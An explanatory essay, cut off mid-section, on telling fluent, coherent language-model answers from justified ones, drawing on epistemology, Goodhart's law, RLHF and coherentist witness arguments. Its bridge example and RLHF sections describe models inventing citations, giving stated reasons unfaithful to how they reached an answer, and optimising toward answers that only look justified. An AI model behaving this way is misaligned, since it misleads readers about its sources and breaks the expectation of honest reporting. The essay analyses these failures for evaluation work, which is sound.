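# When fluent answers stand in for reasons: telling coherence from justification in language-model output

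## Fluency, coherence and justification

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Their answers to factual questions can be hard to evaluate because an answer can be fluent, confident and coherent without giving readers good reason to believe it. The difficulty grows when developers train a model on readers' approval, since readers may be approving of the prose rather than the reasons.

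### Four properties of an answer

Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, whether or not what it says is true. Surface coherence means that the parts of an answer fit together without gaps or visible contradictions. Truth depends on how things are. An answer that says a bridge opened in 1931 is true if the bridge opened in 1931, however the answer is worded. Justification, also called warrant, is good reason to believe a claim.

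Philosophers have long kept truth and justification apart. The traditional analysis of knowledge, which *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies to language models, treats truth, justification and belief as separate conditions. A lucky guess is true without justification, and a traveller who trusts a misprinted timetable has justification without truth. (What kind of reason counts as good enough is a question on which theories of justification differ.)

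Fluency and coherence are easier to confuse, partly because evaluators define them differently. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes coherence in fluency, with a scoring guide for automated graders that defines a fluent response as "grammatical, coherent, and natural to read". The guide in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) instructs the grader to judge only language quality and ignore factual content. Its example of flawless writing, "The experiment yielded promising results, confirming the effectiveness of our approach", describes an experiment that never took place. This is a reasonable way to score fluency, as long as nobody later reads the score as a judgment of whether the claim is true.

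### One bridge, three answers

Suppose a town's records correctly show that its bridge opened in 1931. Someone asks three language models what year it opened.

Answer A gives 1931 and cites the council minutes. The minutes exist, and they record the opening.

Answer B also gives 1931. It cites a local history, complete with author, publisher and page number. No such book exists.

Answer C gives 1928 and explains how the bridge came to be built. A flood washed away the ferry landing in 1925, the council approved a loan the following winter, the piers went up in 1927, and the mayor opened the bridge the next spring. The model made all of this up, but the dates are consistent with one another.

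| Answer | Fluent | Coherent on the page | True | Justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 1931, real minutes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: 1931, invented book | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C: 1928, invented history | yes | yes | no | no |

Fluency and coherence do not distinguish the entries in this table. If anything, they favour C, which has more parts and fits them together neatly.

B is the awkward case because a grader with an answer key would mark it correct, but a reader who believes 1931 because of the invented book is right by luck. The next invented book may come with a wrong year. The reader might have another reason to trust B, such as a record showing that this model usually gets local history right. That record would be evidence of the model's reliability, meaning how often the process behind its answers gives true ones to questions of that kind, but the book would still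 add no support for the date.

A and B also look alike, since each gives a year and a reference in the proper form. A reader cannot tell them apart by rereading them and would have to check an archive and a library catalogue. Even a genuine source does not guarantee truth, because if the clerk had written down the wrong year, A would have been justified but false.

A hurried reader might prefer C because it offers an explanation, in which the flood accounts for the bridge and the loan accounts for the delay, while A gives only a date and a pointer to some dull documents. C also contains the sort of detail that a person would normally know only from having read the records. And it feels finished, whereas checking A means finding the minutes, even though C needs checking more.

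Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) write in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people infer accuracy from how easily they take in a message, and that they treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge when they have no better clue. These habits are understandable because, as the three point out, fluency in everyday conversation usually goes with familiarity, honesty and competence.

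### Why good prose used to be a clue

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about. Good writing served as a proxy for care and knowledge because it took effort to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) explains the reasoning for job applications, drawing on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. Tailoring a letter to a particular job takes time and effort, but it is easier for able applicants, so they tend to do more of it, and an employer can learn something from the result. The letter would reveal much less if tailoring it were equally hard for everyone.

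Researchers have also relied on precise writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that new findings come out of years of refinement, so the ability to state them precisely is a "very imperfect" proxy for the care that went into the work. They add that polished prose loses its value as a signal as it takes less effort to produce.

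The same is true of C's paragraph about the bridge. Thirty years ago, someone who could write it had most likely spent an afternoon with the town's records, since few people would bother to forge the history of a small bridge. A language model can produce the paragraph in seconds, and an invented version takes no more work than a true one. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the paragraph alone whether anyone consulted the records.

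The form of the answers people receive has also changed. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to judge, whereas a language model, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues observe, produces a single finished answer. Someone searching for the bridge might have found the minutes, and would at least have noticed that the local history was missing.

### Goodhart's law

When fluent text is easy to produce, fluency becomes a weaker sign of justification, even if nobody is deliberately aiming for it. Aiming for fluency weakens the sign in another way, usually called Goodhart's law, a term that comes from monetary policy.

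In the early 1970s central banks began to target measures of the money supply to try to control inflation, choosing those that had moved most steadily with national income. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of a first-person account that appears to be by the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In an interview for a book about targets and box-ticking, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

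The version most people quote comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and stronger. Goodhart's regularity only *tends* to collapse, so a proxy can get somewhat worse under pressure and still be worth using.

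Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding ring sales. They might predict births a year or so later, and the correlation could be real. But if a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation would no longer hold, because it depended on how people behaved when nobody was interfering with ring sales.

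*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. For someone evaluating a language model, the goal is justified answers and the proxy is a score that readers, or programs imitating readers, give to the text. How much of the relationship survives depends on how well the score tracked justification to begin with and how strongly developers optimise for it.

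### How developers train a language model

Training usually has several stages, and at each one an answer can be judged by how it looks rather than by whether anything supports it.

Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that follows and computes a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the text reads "the bridge opened in 1931" and the model gave "1931" a probability of 0.2. The loss is about 1.6. If an adjustment to the model's internal numbers raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training consists of a vast number of such adjustments. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text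 and repeats.

*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) attributes the fluency of these systems to this training, since text that is statistically probable tends to read smoothly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion: the model separates likely continuations from unlikely ones and never true from false, so that plausibility becomes a surrogate for justification. As a description of the loss formula this seems right. As a description of the answers it needs the qualification, which they partly grant, that the likely continuation is often the true one. Where many people have written accurately about a subject, predicting their text well means getting the facts right. A small town's bridge is a different matter. The training text may hold thousands of local histories and hardly a sentence about this bridge, so the model can reproduce the manner of a local history far better than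 the date. (They also hold that language models have no representation of the world at any scale. That is a much more contentious claim, and nothing in the bridge example depends on it.)

A model at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. The next steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DeVilling (2025) describes them in *The Polite Liar* in the same order as OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work.

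Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. If the examples cite sources, it learns to cite sources. But the examples don't include the archive research that made those citations worth having, so a model can learn to produce citations without doing anything equivalent to that research. Answer B may be an example of this.

Raters, the people who score or compare the model's answers, typically see two answers to one question and pick the better one. If a rater has the council minutes and enough time, a choice of A over C reflects justification. If the rater has only ninety seconds and no minutes, the choice can reflect only how the two answers read and what the rater already knows about bridges. DeVilling maintains that raters favour polished, comprehensive answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty. His paper is a philosophical argument,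 not a measurement, so this claim is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. It gives each answer a number. In the common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer C is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_C)),

where r_A and r_C are the two numbers. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two means about 88%. Training shifts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

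The rater's reason is lost at this stage. Suppose a conscientious rater reads the minutes in the archive and picks A over C. The training data then contain only the two texts and a record of which one won. The reward model might learn to reward naming a document, but B names one too. If the model has only the text of the answers, with no access to the sources and no knowledge of the town, it cannot distinguish A from B, and better raters alone would not change that.

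In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The cycle runs many times, and no person reads most of what the model writes. This training puts pressure on the score in Goodhart's sense. It will make answers better justified if the easiest way to raise the score is to find the right document, but it can produce more answers like B and C if it is easier to write answers that only sound as though the document had been found.

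A rater who knows the right year will prefer A to C, and that preference feeds into the reward, so DeVilling goes too far in concluding that under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing pushes the model towards it. He is more convincing when he draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Answer C is closer to bullshit, because the process that produced 1928 need not have aimed at a true date or a false one.

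Developers can also reward a model for results that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests or a correct sum. An answer's appearance is less likely to mislead in these cases. Few historical questions can be checked this way. For the rest, the score has to come from a rater, a reward model or another language model acting as an automated judge, and its reliability depends on whether the scoring used anything beyond the text of the answer.

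## Choosing what kind of justification to require

An evaluator who wants a score to reflect more than the text of an answer must choose what else to assess, and there are three main candidates. Reliability is the system's rate of true answers to similar questions. Support requires that the stated reasons be real, not invented, and that they make the conclusion likely or prove it. Faithfulness is a match between the stated reasons and whatever produced the answer, and it fails when a model arrives at an answer one way and explains it another.

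Suppose an evaluator could see how each system arrived at its answer about the bridge, and also knew how well each one usually did on local history. The requirements could then come apart like this:

| Answer, and how the system reached it | Reliability | Support | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: read the minutes and took 1931 from them, but usually picks the wrong document | no | yes | yes |
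| A: produced 1931 from its training, then looked for a document to cite; usually right | yes | yes | no |
| B: produced 1931 from its training and invented a book; usually right | yes | no | no |
| C: made up the flood, the loan and the piers, then worked out 1928 from them; usually wrong | no | no | yes |

A appears twice because its text is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the system read the minutes before or after it had a date. If the model wrote C's story before it reached the year, the story did produce 1928, so C's reasons are faithful to how the model got its answer but worthless as support for the date.

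Each kind of justification requires different evidence. Assessing reliability requires a batch of similar questions with known answers, because one answer reveals almost nothing about it. Assessing support requires checking the particular answer against the archive. Assessing faithfulness requires an experiment on the system, such as removing the minutes and asking again.

### What the reader has to go on

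Philosophers disagree about whether a believer must have access to what justifies a belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, internalists require a justifying reason to be something the believer can consciously call on, such as a memory or a piece of evidence. Externalists require the belief to have come about in a way that makes it likely to be true, whether or not the believer can tell. Under reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it.

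Internalism and reliabilism are theories about beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether a language model has any, so pairing internalism with support and reliabilism with reliability is not straightforward. It is easier to ask what justifies the reader in believing the model's answer, 1931, because this doesn't require the model to have reasons of its own. An internalist will ask what the reader has to go on, which might be the minutes or knowledge of the system's past performance. A reliabilist will ask whether the reader's way of forming the belief usually leads to the truth.

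Requiring a language model to state its reasons can lead it to give false ones. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* points out. Perhaps the forgotten reason still justifies the belief, or perhaps people can rely on feeling sure of it because such feelings have usually been right. A language model that gives the capital of France without a source is in a similar position. If an evaluator demands a citation, the model may supply one that had nothing to do with the answer or, like B's, one that does not exist.

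A good record doesn't rule out luck, though. Suppose a normally reliable clock has stopped at three, and someone glances at it at three the next day. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to show that a person can have a justified true belief and still not know. DeVilling describes a worse case, in which a commercial model with no access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm in October 2024. The answer might have been right by luck, and even an excellent record on Japanese history would have been no reason to trust the model about the time.

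Requiring support leads to a regress, because each reason needs support too. The minutes support the year 1931, but something has to support the minutes, and so on. Foundationalists end the regress at basic beliefs that need no further support, such as simple perceptual beliefs, while coherentists let beliefs support one another by fitting together. In practice, an evaluator stops much earlier, at a kind of source that people in the field accept. Two evaluators who stop in different places can give the same answer different scores, so the scoring guide should state where to stop.

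### Having a reason and believing for that reason

A person can have a good reason to believe something but believe it for a bad one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has the evidence but believes out of wishful thinking. This person has propositional justification, which is good reason to believe the proposition, but lacks doxastic justification, which also requires believing it *for* that reason. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it.

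In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight grisly murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer believes he is innocent of the eighth because his cards indicate it, and he trusts the cards completely. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the same thing. He can see that the reasoning works, but he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been caught that only the cards could convince him.

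Lehrer meant his case to suggest that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher most closely associated with reliabilism, found this unconvincing. He thought that if the lawyer believes his client is innocent only because of the cards, he neither knows it nor is justified in believing it.

The jury doesn't have to settle this. Jurors who follow the complicated reasoning and find it sound have good grounds to acquit on the eighth charge, regardless of the cards. But someone choosing a lawyer for another trial should care a great deal about the cards. Faithfulness matters in language models for much the same reason. A reader who has seen the date in the minutes learns nothing more about the bridge from knowing that the minutes produced the answer. But a reader who takes the citation as a sign that the system consults archives, and expects it to do so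 for the next bridge, is relying on faithfulness.

One philosophical account of basing, Kevin McCain's, suggests a test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a reason causes a belief, roughly, if changing the reason would change the belief in a regular way. We can test this by removing the minutes and seeing whether the model still answers 1931.

But an answer can have more than one sufficient cause. A model that could get 1931 either from the minutes or from its training would give the same date without the minutes, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the minutes played no part. McCain's account sets such redundant causes aside in its definition, but they are harder to exclude in an experiment.

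*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists rival accounts of basing, including one that appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. Whatever its merits for people, this account would make faithfulness a nearly empty requirement for language models. A model can write a defence of almost any answer on request, and that defence would then count as the answer's basis.

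### Taking a model's word for it

Hardly anyone who asks about the bridge will visit the archive. Most will trust the answer, just as they trust other people for most of what they know about history, and philosophers disagree about what entitles them to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes reductionists, who hold that trust in testimony has to rest on other sources, such as perception and induction, from anti-reductionists, who hold that testimony is a source of warrant in itself. Under the strongest form of reductionism, which *The Epistemology of Testimony* calls global reductionism, hearers are justified only if they can offer sufficient grounds that do not come from testimony.

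That is a lot to ask of someone listening to other people. Nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of what they have been told, and young children learn from their parents without any theory of why parents are trustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists both points among the arguments for asking less of listeners. Another is the assurance view, on which a speaker who tells someone something also vouches for it.

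These arguments are less persuasive when the speaker is a language model. A town clerk who vouches for the wrong year can be embarrassed, corrected, or even dismissed, but it is unclear what a model risks when it produces the words "I assure you". Anti-reductionists also stress that people learn from testimony as members of a community of knowers, and it is far from obvious that a model belongs to one.

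The demand for positive reasons is also much easier to meet for a model than for a person. An evaluator can put a thousand questions about local history to a model in an afternoon and count the true answers, while no clerk would agree to answer that many. A strict reductionist would still object that most readers will learn the count from somebody's report, which is more testimony. The count also applies only to the version tested, which the developer may have replaced since.

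### Is it all bullshit?

Some philosophers would say that this treats language models too much like speakers who are trying to get things right. They start from Frankfurt's idea, in *On Bullshit*, that bullshit is speech indifferent to truth. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false, and that the bullshitter may not want to deceive anyone about the facts but does try to deceive people about "his enterprise". A student who talks in a seminar about a book he has not read may say several true things, but he is hiding that he is only trying to sound as though he has read it.

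Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, apply the term "bullshit" to ChatGPT. They call speech soft bullshit if it is indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about their agenda. Their argument that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit is meant to hold whether or not the model has intentions. If it has none, it cannot intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have come from a design meant to produce convincing, human-like text rather than true text. They accept that the text will often be true, but reply that good bullshit often is. They consider the claim that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit more controversial, because it depends on treating the model as having intentions or something close to them.

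The no-intentions half of this argument would apply equally well to a rock. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge this but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. But *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that indifference, too, requires a speaker with beliefs and aims, so attributing it to a model is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, points out in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) that Frankfurt's bullshitter is pursuing some ulterior end, and that the concept doesn't apply without one. An actor rehearsing a play, for example, is indifferent to whether his lines are true, but we don't call that bullshit.

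DeVilling replies that there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". On his definition an assertion is bullshit when the impression it makes governs it, rather than the evidence, and a training process can bring that about with no intention anywhere in the model. This does avoid the category mistake. The price is that bullshit becomes a matter of degree, since training can reward true answers a lot, a little or not at all, and the question of how much has to be settled by measurement. (*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" for the purpose.)

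Routledge also uses a compass to explain how something without understanding can be reliable. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. The analogy seems right, but it also implies a risk that Routledge only hints at when he says that accuracy depends on the training data. A compass goes wrong next to a large piece of iron, and looks exactly the same when it does. A language model may fail in the same way when asked about something its training data barely covers, such as a small town's bridge.

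A more radical doubt is whether chatbot output says anything at all. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) connects the charge of bullshit with the view that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) considers the further worry that, on fairly orthodox assumptions, meaningful language requires a speaker with the right intentions. If chatbots lack those intentions, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on the screen would be neither true nor false, and an evaluator would have nothing to grade. An evaluator can proceed without resolving this, because a person who reads the string as ordinary English will come to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that belief is true or false even if the string is neither.

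### Epistemia and a system that is almost always right

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object more broadly to what they call "epistemia," a condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation. The reader feels they have an answer without having done any of the work of judging it. In their view, the harm is that nobody has evaluated the answer. They say this does not depend on error rates and persists even when the answers are accurate.

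Suppose a system has answered 10,000 questions about when bridges opened and got 9,990 of them right. It gives only the year. A reader who knows this record asks about a bridge and believes the answer. She has no minutes and has weighed no evidence about the bridge, so on this account she is a clear case of epistemia.

She still has a very good reason to believe the year, because a source with this record is wrong about one time in a thousand. If she misreads the old handwriting in the archive one time in fifty, requiring her to judge for herself would make her wrong twenty times as often. People rely on thermometers and railway timetables this way, and it would be strange to say they have no justification because a thermometer holds no beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish epistemia from ordinary over-trust in machines on the ground that over-trust presupposes an agent that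 could deserve trust, but a thermometer can deserve reliance without being an agent.

So a system's accuracy can justify a reader in believing its answer, provided she knows about its record. If she doesn't know the record and believes the year it gives because the sentence reads well, she was lucky in her choice of system, since she would have believed the same sentence from a worse one. This part of the epistemia argument survives, and it is serious because many people who ask a chatbot a question have never seen a record of how well it answers questions like theirs.

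The record also has to cover questions like the reader's. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 bridges were famous and the system got every one right, while the other 100 were in small towns and it got 90 right. The total is still 9,990, but the error rate for small-town bridges is one in ten, a hundred times the overall rate. A reader who makes one mistake in fifty when she uses the archive would do better to go there for a small-town bridge. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. One answer belongs to many kinds of process, each with its own rate of success, and reliabilism has no agreed way of choosing among them. An evaluator still has to choose, and a narrow category that matches the reader's question is usually safer than a broad one, as long as it contains enough questions to estimate an error rate.

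The argument is also stronger for a community than for a single reader. If everyone relies on the system, no one will find the ten errors or notice if an update raises the number to fifty. Some people therefore have to keep checking the archives for the system's record to remain good evidence of its accuracy.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are closer to this position than their remark about error rates suggests. They want evaluators to test whether a system declines to answer when it should, whether its conclusions change properly when causes change, and whether it still works when familiar correlations break down. They write that the thing to evaluate is "the reliability of the *pipeline*". Much of this testing would measure error rates under harder conditions.

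Their other premise, that language models have no internal machinery for verification, is weaker when the system is more than a language model. Many current systems can search the web, open documents and run code before they answer. A system that looks up the time in Tokyo is no longer guessing, and one that runs its program and rewrites it after a test fails has checked a claim against something outside its own text. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* similarly suggests that retrieval and formal verification can constrain the output without giving the model any concern for truth.

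Quattrociocchi and colleagues call retrieval and tools "partial mitigations". They say that these do not by themselves produce belief, understanding or accountability, and that they can make the output more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible. They may well be right about accountability. But a reader who wants to know the year needs it checked, and the system can do some of that checking without believing anything. It may still have failed to do so this time, by opening the wrong town's minutes, copying the wrong date from the right ones, or attaching the minutes to a year it already had.

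### Which requirement for which use

For a quick fact, reliability is usually enough. Someone settling an argument in a pub about when the bridge opened needs only a system with a good record on local history. If the town council wants the year for a bronze plaque, the question is the same, but the council should ask for supporting evidence because a mistake matters much more and checking the minutes takes little effort.

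Medical advice calls for more justification. A patient usually cannot judge the reasons and so depends on the system's reliability, measured on similar patients, since a high average can hide a group for whom the system does badly. A doctor can also check whether the guidelines and the patient's notes support the advice. Faithfulness matters too whenever the doctor means to adapt the advice. Suppose a system recommends a low dose and gives poor kidney function as the reason. The doctor will expect it to recommend a higher dose for someone with healthy kidneys. If the patient's age actually produced the low dose, the stated reason may be medically sound for this patient but still mislead the doctor about the next one.

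Faithfulness matters even more when someone needs to know why a system made its decision. If a bank's system refuses a loan and cites the applicant's income, a regulator checking for discrimination needs to know whether income caused the refusal. A low income would support the decision, but it wouldn't show that the system refused the loan for that reason.

With a mathematical proof, support can be enough by itself. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the system that wrote it fails ninety-nine times in a hundred, and even if the system found the result in a way the proof does not mention. A user can therefore let the system make a hundred attempts and discard the failures. This works only if someone can tell a valid proof from an invalid one, either by following every step or by using a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof in a formal language. With a checker,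 a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A reader who can neither follow the proof nor use a checker has to rely on how often the system's proofs have turned out to be valid.

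## Judging how much coherence counts as evidence

A reader who can't check an answer's sources can still see whether its parts fit together. The flood, the loan and the mayor in Answer C fit together easily, but its date is wrong. Coherence can still be evidence. Detectives and historians rely on it all the time, and some philosophers have thought that it is what justifies our beliefs. Its value as evidence depends mostly on where the parts came from.

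### Why a coherentist need not believe answer C

Coherentism is the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together. Laurence BonJour published its best-known modern version in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists his criteria for coherence. A coherent system of beliefs has to be logically consistent. It is more coherent if its beliefs are probable in light of one another, if many of them support others, and if it doesn't split into unconnected parts or contain unexplained anomalies. BonJour says little about how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

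C does well on all of them, which seems to count against the theory. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. A system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with reality. A related objection is that we could tell an equally coherent story in which the bridge opened in 1934, and the two stories can't both be right.

BonJour had an answer to this. His theory applies to everything a person believes, over a long period, and not to a paragraph. As Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, explains, the system has to stay coherent and stable, and it has to treat a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs, such as perceptions, as reliable. Someone who had read the council minutes would find that C clashed with them. So a coherentist has no special reason to believe C, and can object to it for the same reason as anyone else. (BonJour has since given up coherentism.)

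The part of the theory that matters more to an evaluator is an argument about witnesses.

### Ten suspects and two witnesses

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Any one report might be weak evidence. But if the witnesses were not telling the truth, they could have told any of many false stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to pick the same one.

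Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. A witness names the real culprit with probability 0.3, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If Smith is guilty, the chance that the witness names him is 0.3. If he is innocent, it is 0.7/9, or about 0.078. A report naming Smith is therefore about 3.86 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by that number, 3.86. Smith's odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 0.10. One report brings them to 3 to 7, or 0.30. A second independent report multiplies them by 3.86 again, which gives a probability of about 0.62.

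| Reports naming Smith | Witnesses right 3 times in 10 | Witnesses right 1 time in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Two, independent | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Three, independent | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Two, the second copied from the first | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The copied report adds nothing because the second witness would have repeated the name whether or not it was right. Even partial copying greatly weakens the evidence. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise reports independently, the agreement raises Smith's probability only to 0.34. The two statements look the same as two independent ones.

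If there are ten suspects, witnesses who are right one time in ten do no better than picking a suspect at random. They are as likely to name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty, so his guilt is no more probable however many of them name him.

### Can agreement make something out of nothing?

Lewis concluded that each report must have some credibility of its own before agreement can make the reports more credible. He thought the coherence of a novel gives us no reason to take its contents as fact. BonJour disagreed, and argued that independent witnesses who agree would eventually convince us even if we knew they were habitual liars.

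Lewis was right, on the usual way of stating the question. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that if no report changes the probability of a claim by itself, and the reports are independent given the facts, then all of them together leave it unchanged. Erik Olsson later proved a more general version. The right-hand column of the table is an example. If the witnesses are known liars, each right only one time in twenty, two independent reports naming Smith *reduce* the probability that it was Smith to about 0.02.

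Roche suggests that BonJour used a different sense of credibility, in which a report lacks credibility if it leaves the claim no more likely true than false. After one report in the left-hand column, Smith is still probably innocent, but after two he is probably guilty. On that reading, BonJour was right about such cases, and he and Lewis disagreed because they used the word differently.

Roche also explains why the proof seems so surprising. People tend to think that witnesses who are as likely to lie as to tell the truth have no credibility. But with ten suspects, a liar could name any of nine innocent people. A report from such a witness raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.10 to 0.50, so the witness has a great deal of credibility. A witness with no credibility would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

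We may also be unsure how reliable the witnesses are, and their agreement can be evidence about that. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) sets out Olsson's model of this, in which either both witnesses are perfectly reliable or both are guessing. Suppose the probability that they are reliable is 0.10. A single report naming Smith doesn't change this, since reliable witnesses and guessers are equally likely to name him, but it raises the probability that he is guilty from 0.10 to 0.19. If the second witness also names him, the probability that he is guilty rises to 0.57, and the probability that the witnesses are reliable rises from 0.10 to 0.53.

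Poston thinks the proofs show less than Huemer and Olsson first claimed. One night he saw a curious shadow in his young son's bedroom and dismissed it. The next day his son said something like "snake", apparently in play, and a few days later his daughter, playing with her brother, said "Oh, it's a snake". None of this had meant anything to him separately, but now he searched the room and found one. Poston's point is that noticing the fit can change what we take the earlier reports to be worth, so their credibility doesn't have to come first. His critics reply that an ideal reasoner would have given the shadow some tiny weight from the start. I doubt much hangs on this in practice, because both sides would search the room. (One might also wonder whether his daughter had got the idea from her brother.)

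Huemer later changed his mind about what probability theory rules out. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper, he argues that a coherentist doesn't need strictly independent witnesses. The coherentist needs only that, once the first witness has made a claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two witnesses each say yes half the time whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, they always give the same answer, and if it is false, their answers are unrelated. One yes leaves the claim's probability at one-half, but two raise it to two-thirds. Two noes also raise it to two-thirds, which is absurd. Huemer avoids this result by redefining what it means for a single report to carry no weight, though he still doesn't find coherentism plausible. But his condition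 suggests a useful question to ask about any two statements that agree: would the second have been less likely if the first were false?

### When a longer story is more likely to be true

Adding detail can make a story more coherent but less likely to be true, because the story then contains more claims that could be wrong. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence therefore can't be a guide to truth.

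The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly, which don't fit together well. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which makes the three statements fit together. But "a bird that can't fly" must be at least as probable as "a bird that can't fly and is a penguin".

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this leaves out the evidence. Rick's report is new information, so we should compare the probabilities after hearing the reports. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals: 49 birds that fly, 49 flightless animals that aren't birds, one penguin and one ostrich. Before anyone speaks, the two-part story has a probability of 0.02 and the three-part story 0.01. Suppose also that the speakers are independent, and that each is ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. The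 two-part story then has a probability of 0.17 after Jane and Carl speak, and the three-part story has a probability of 0.48 after Rick speaks too.

So the longer story is more likely to be true, but only because a third person vouched for the third part. If Jane had made up the penguin to support her story, Klein and Warfield would be right. C's flood is much more like Jane's penguin than Rick's. Even if we generously gave each of C's four details a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 0.41.

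### The impossibility results

Perhaps the more coherent of two sets of claims is at least more likely to be true when other things are equal. To test this, philosophers needed a way to measure coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were unrelated. For two claims this is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Another measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed separately, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It can give different results from Shogenji's measure. If two witnesses both name Smith, their claims score 10 on Shogenji's measure when there are ten suspects and 2 when there are two. On the Olsson-Glass measure, the claims score 1 in both cases because they agree completely.

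Bovens and Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no perfect measure of coherence exists. Both proofs assume that the sources are independent, that each has some credibility, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who made them.

*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) gives an example with two sets of three claims. The middle columns below give the probability, before any reports, that a given number of claims are false. The last two give the probability that all three are true once independent sources have reported them. Reliability runs from 0 for a useless source to 1 for a perfect one. At 0.9, a source is a tenth as likely to report a claim if it is false as if it is true, and at 0.5, half as likely.

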